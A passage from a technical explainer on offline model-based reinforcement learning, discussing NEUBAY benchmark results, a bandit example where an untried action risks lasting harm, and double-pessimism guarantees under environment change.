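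Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset in the true environment and kept those settings when they added the penalty. A penalised agent with its own tuning might do better than the one in the table.

Memory explains less of the result than the bandit example might suggest. On nine datasets from NeoRL, another locomotion benchmark, the agent that saw only the current state scored 66.8, slightly above the agent with memory at 64.7. On four maze tasks, however, removing memory lowered the average score from 43.2 to 1.3.

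The quality and breadth of the data matter more. Ni and colleagues group their 33 datasets into three kinds:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The narrow group includes most of the mazes. Over all six mazes, NEUBAY averages 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method. A penalty doesn't always help with narrow data, since even the mildest one reduced the average on the four maze tasks above from 43.2 to 5.0. Ni and colleagues attribute the difficulty to contacts that are hard to model and rewards the agent rarely sees.

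### When trying an action can do lasting harm

In the bandit, a bad pull wastes at most one round. Suppose instead that the first pull of the unseen arm has a probability $f$ of breaking the machine, which then gives no further reward. If the machine doesn't break, the arm gives 0.75 per round. Trying the arm is then worth $75(1-f)$ on average over 100 rounds, while the known arm is worth 50. An agent that maximises average reward tries the unseen arm whenever $f$ is below 1/3. At $f=0.3$, it earns 52.5 on average, 5% more than the known arm gives, but it breaks the machine 30% of the time.

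That may be acceptable for cheap machines. In a hospital, the first patient would bear the risk for the benefit of later patients, and the average return doesn't measure how risk and benefit are divided among them. A designer who objects to this has to penalize the harm in the reward or forbid the action.

The agent also needs a good estimate of $f$, but the data contain no pulls of that arm, so its estimate comes entirely from how the networks extrapolate. If none of the 100 models predicts a breakdown, the agent treats $f$ as zero and pulls the arm. The benchmark scores are weak evidence about this risk, because a simulated robot that falls starts a new episode.

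A penalty large enough to rule out the unseen arm protects every machine but gives up 25 whenever the arm would have been safe. This tradeoff seems reasonable where failures are permanent and the data don't show how likely they are.

### When the environment changes after training

All the guarantees so far concern the environment that produced the data. A robot trained on simulated records may face different friction in the real world, and more records from the simulator won't reveal the difference. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow for such changes by taking two minima:

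$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal M_D}\ \min_{P'\in\Phi(P)}V_{P'}^\pi.$$

The first minimum covers uncertainty about the training environment, and the second covers changes after training. The set $\Phi(P)$ contains all dynamics within a chosen distance $\rho$ of $P$ at each state-action pair.

Suppose that in the two-action problem, every transition may later carry an extra 10% chance of ending in the state with reward 0. The state with reward 0.6 is then worth $0.6/(1-0.9\times0.9)\approx3.16$ instead of 6, and $a$ is worth $0.9\times0.9\times3.16\approx2.56$ instead of 5.4. At the lowest success rate in CPPO's version space, $b$ is worth 0.47. The planner therefore picks $a$, which is guaranteed to be worth at least 2.56 whether or not the change occurs.

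For episodes of $T$ steps, Blanchet and colleagues compare the learned policy with the one that has the best worst-case value over the set. If $\Phi$ uses total variation distance, the gap in worst-case value is at most of order

$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{C_\Phi\,\ln(\text{size of the model class}/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, their bound has a further factor that grows exponentially with $T$. Both results assume that the class contains the true training dynamics, and that the designer fixes the set in advance. The data can't supply $\rho$, since they come from only one environment.

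The coverage condition is stronger than CPPO's. The coefficient $C_\Phi$ is the comparator's average density ratio at the worst step and under the worst dynamics in the set, so the data must cover the states the comparator would visit after the change. In the two-action problem, the state with reward 0 makes up about 0.3% of the recorded visits at each later step. With the extra 10% chance, the comparator $a$ could be in that state 65% of the time after ten transitions. Its average ratio at that step rises from about 1 to 142, and would be infinite if the data contained only $a$.

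A full total variation set is even more demanding, because it lets the changed dynamics put probability $\rho$ on whichever state the data cover least. With $S$ states, $C_\Phi$ is at least $\rho^2S$. For continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, $C_\Phi$ is infinite, because the dynamics can put probability $\rho$ on an arbitrarily small region. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even though Blanchet and colleagues' model classes include neural networks.

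The second minimum could also help when the model class is slightly wrong. If the version space keeps a model within $\rho$ of the true dynamics at every state-action pair, that model's uncertainty set contains the true dynamics, and the double minimum is again a lower bound on the policy's value. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.01$, the second minimum lowers a policy's estimated value by at most 0.9. Blanchet and colleagues don't claim this use, and data from part of the state space can't confirm that a model is this accurate everywhere.

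### Remedies and remaining claims

| Failed assumption | Remedy | Claim that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover no policy as good as the one in use | Relative pessimism | No worse than the policy in use, if the class contains the true model and the search finds the worst one |
| No one can justify a penalty | Posterior sampling | A small gap on average over the prior, for comparators that the data cover |
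| The value head is unreliable where short rollouts end | Long rollouts with an uncertainty cut-off | Good benchmark scores on some kinds of data, but no lower bound |
| The environment changes after training | Double pessimism | Close to the best worst-case value, if the change lies in the chosen set and the data cover its effects |
| The model class is wrong by an unknown amount | Keep the policy in use | The performance already observed, while conditions stay the same |
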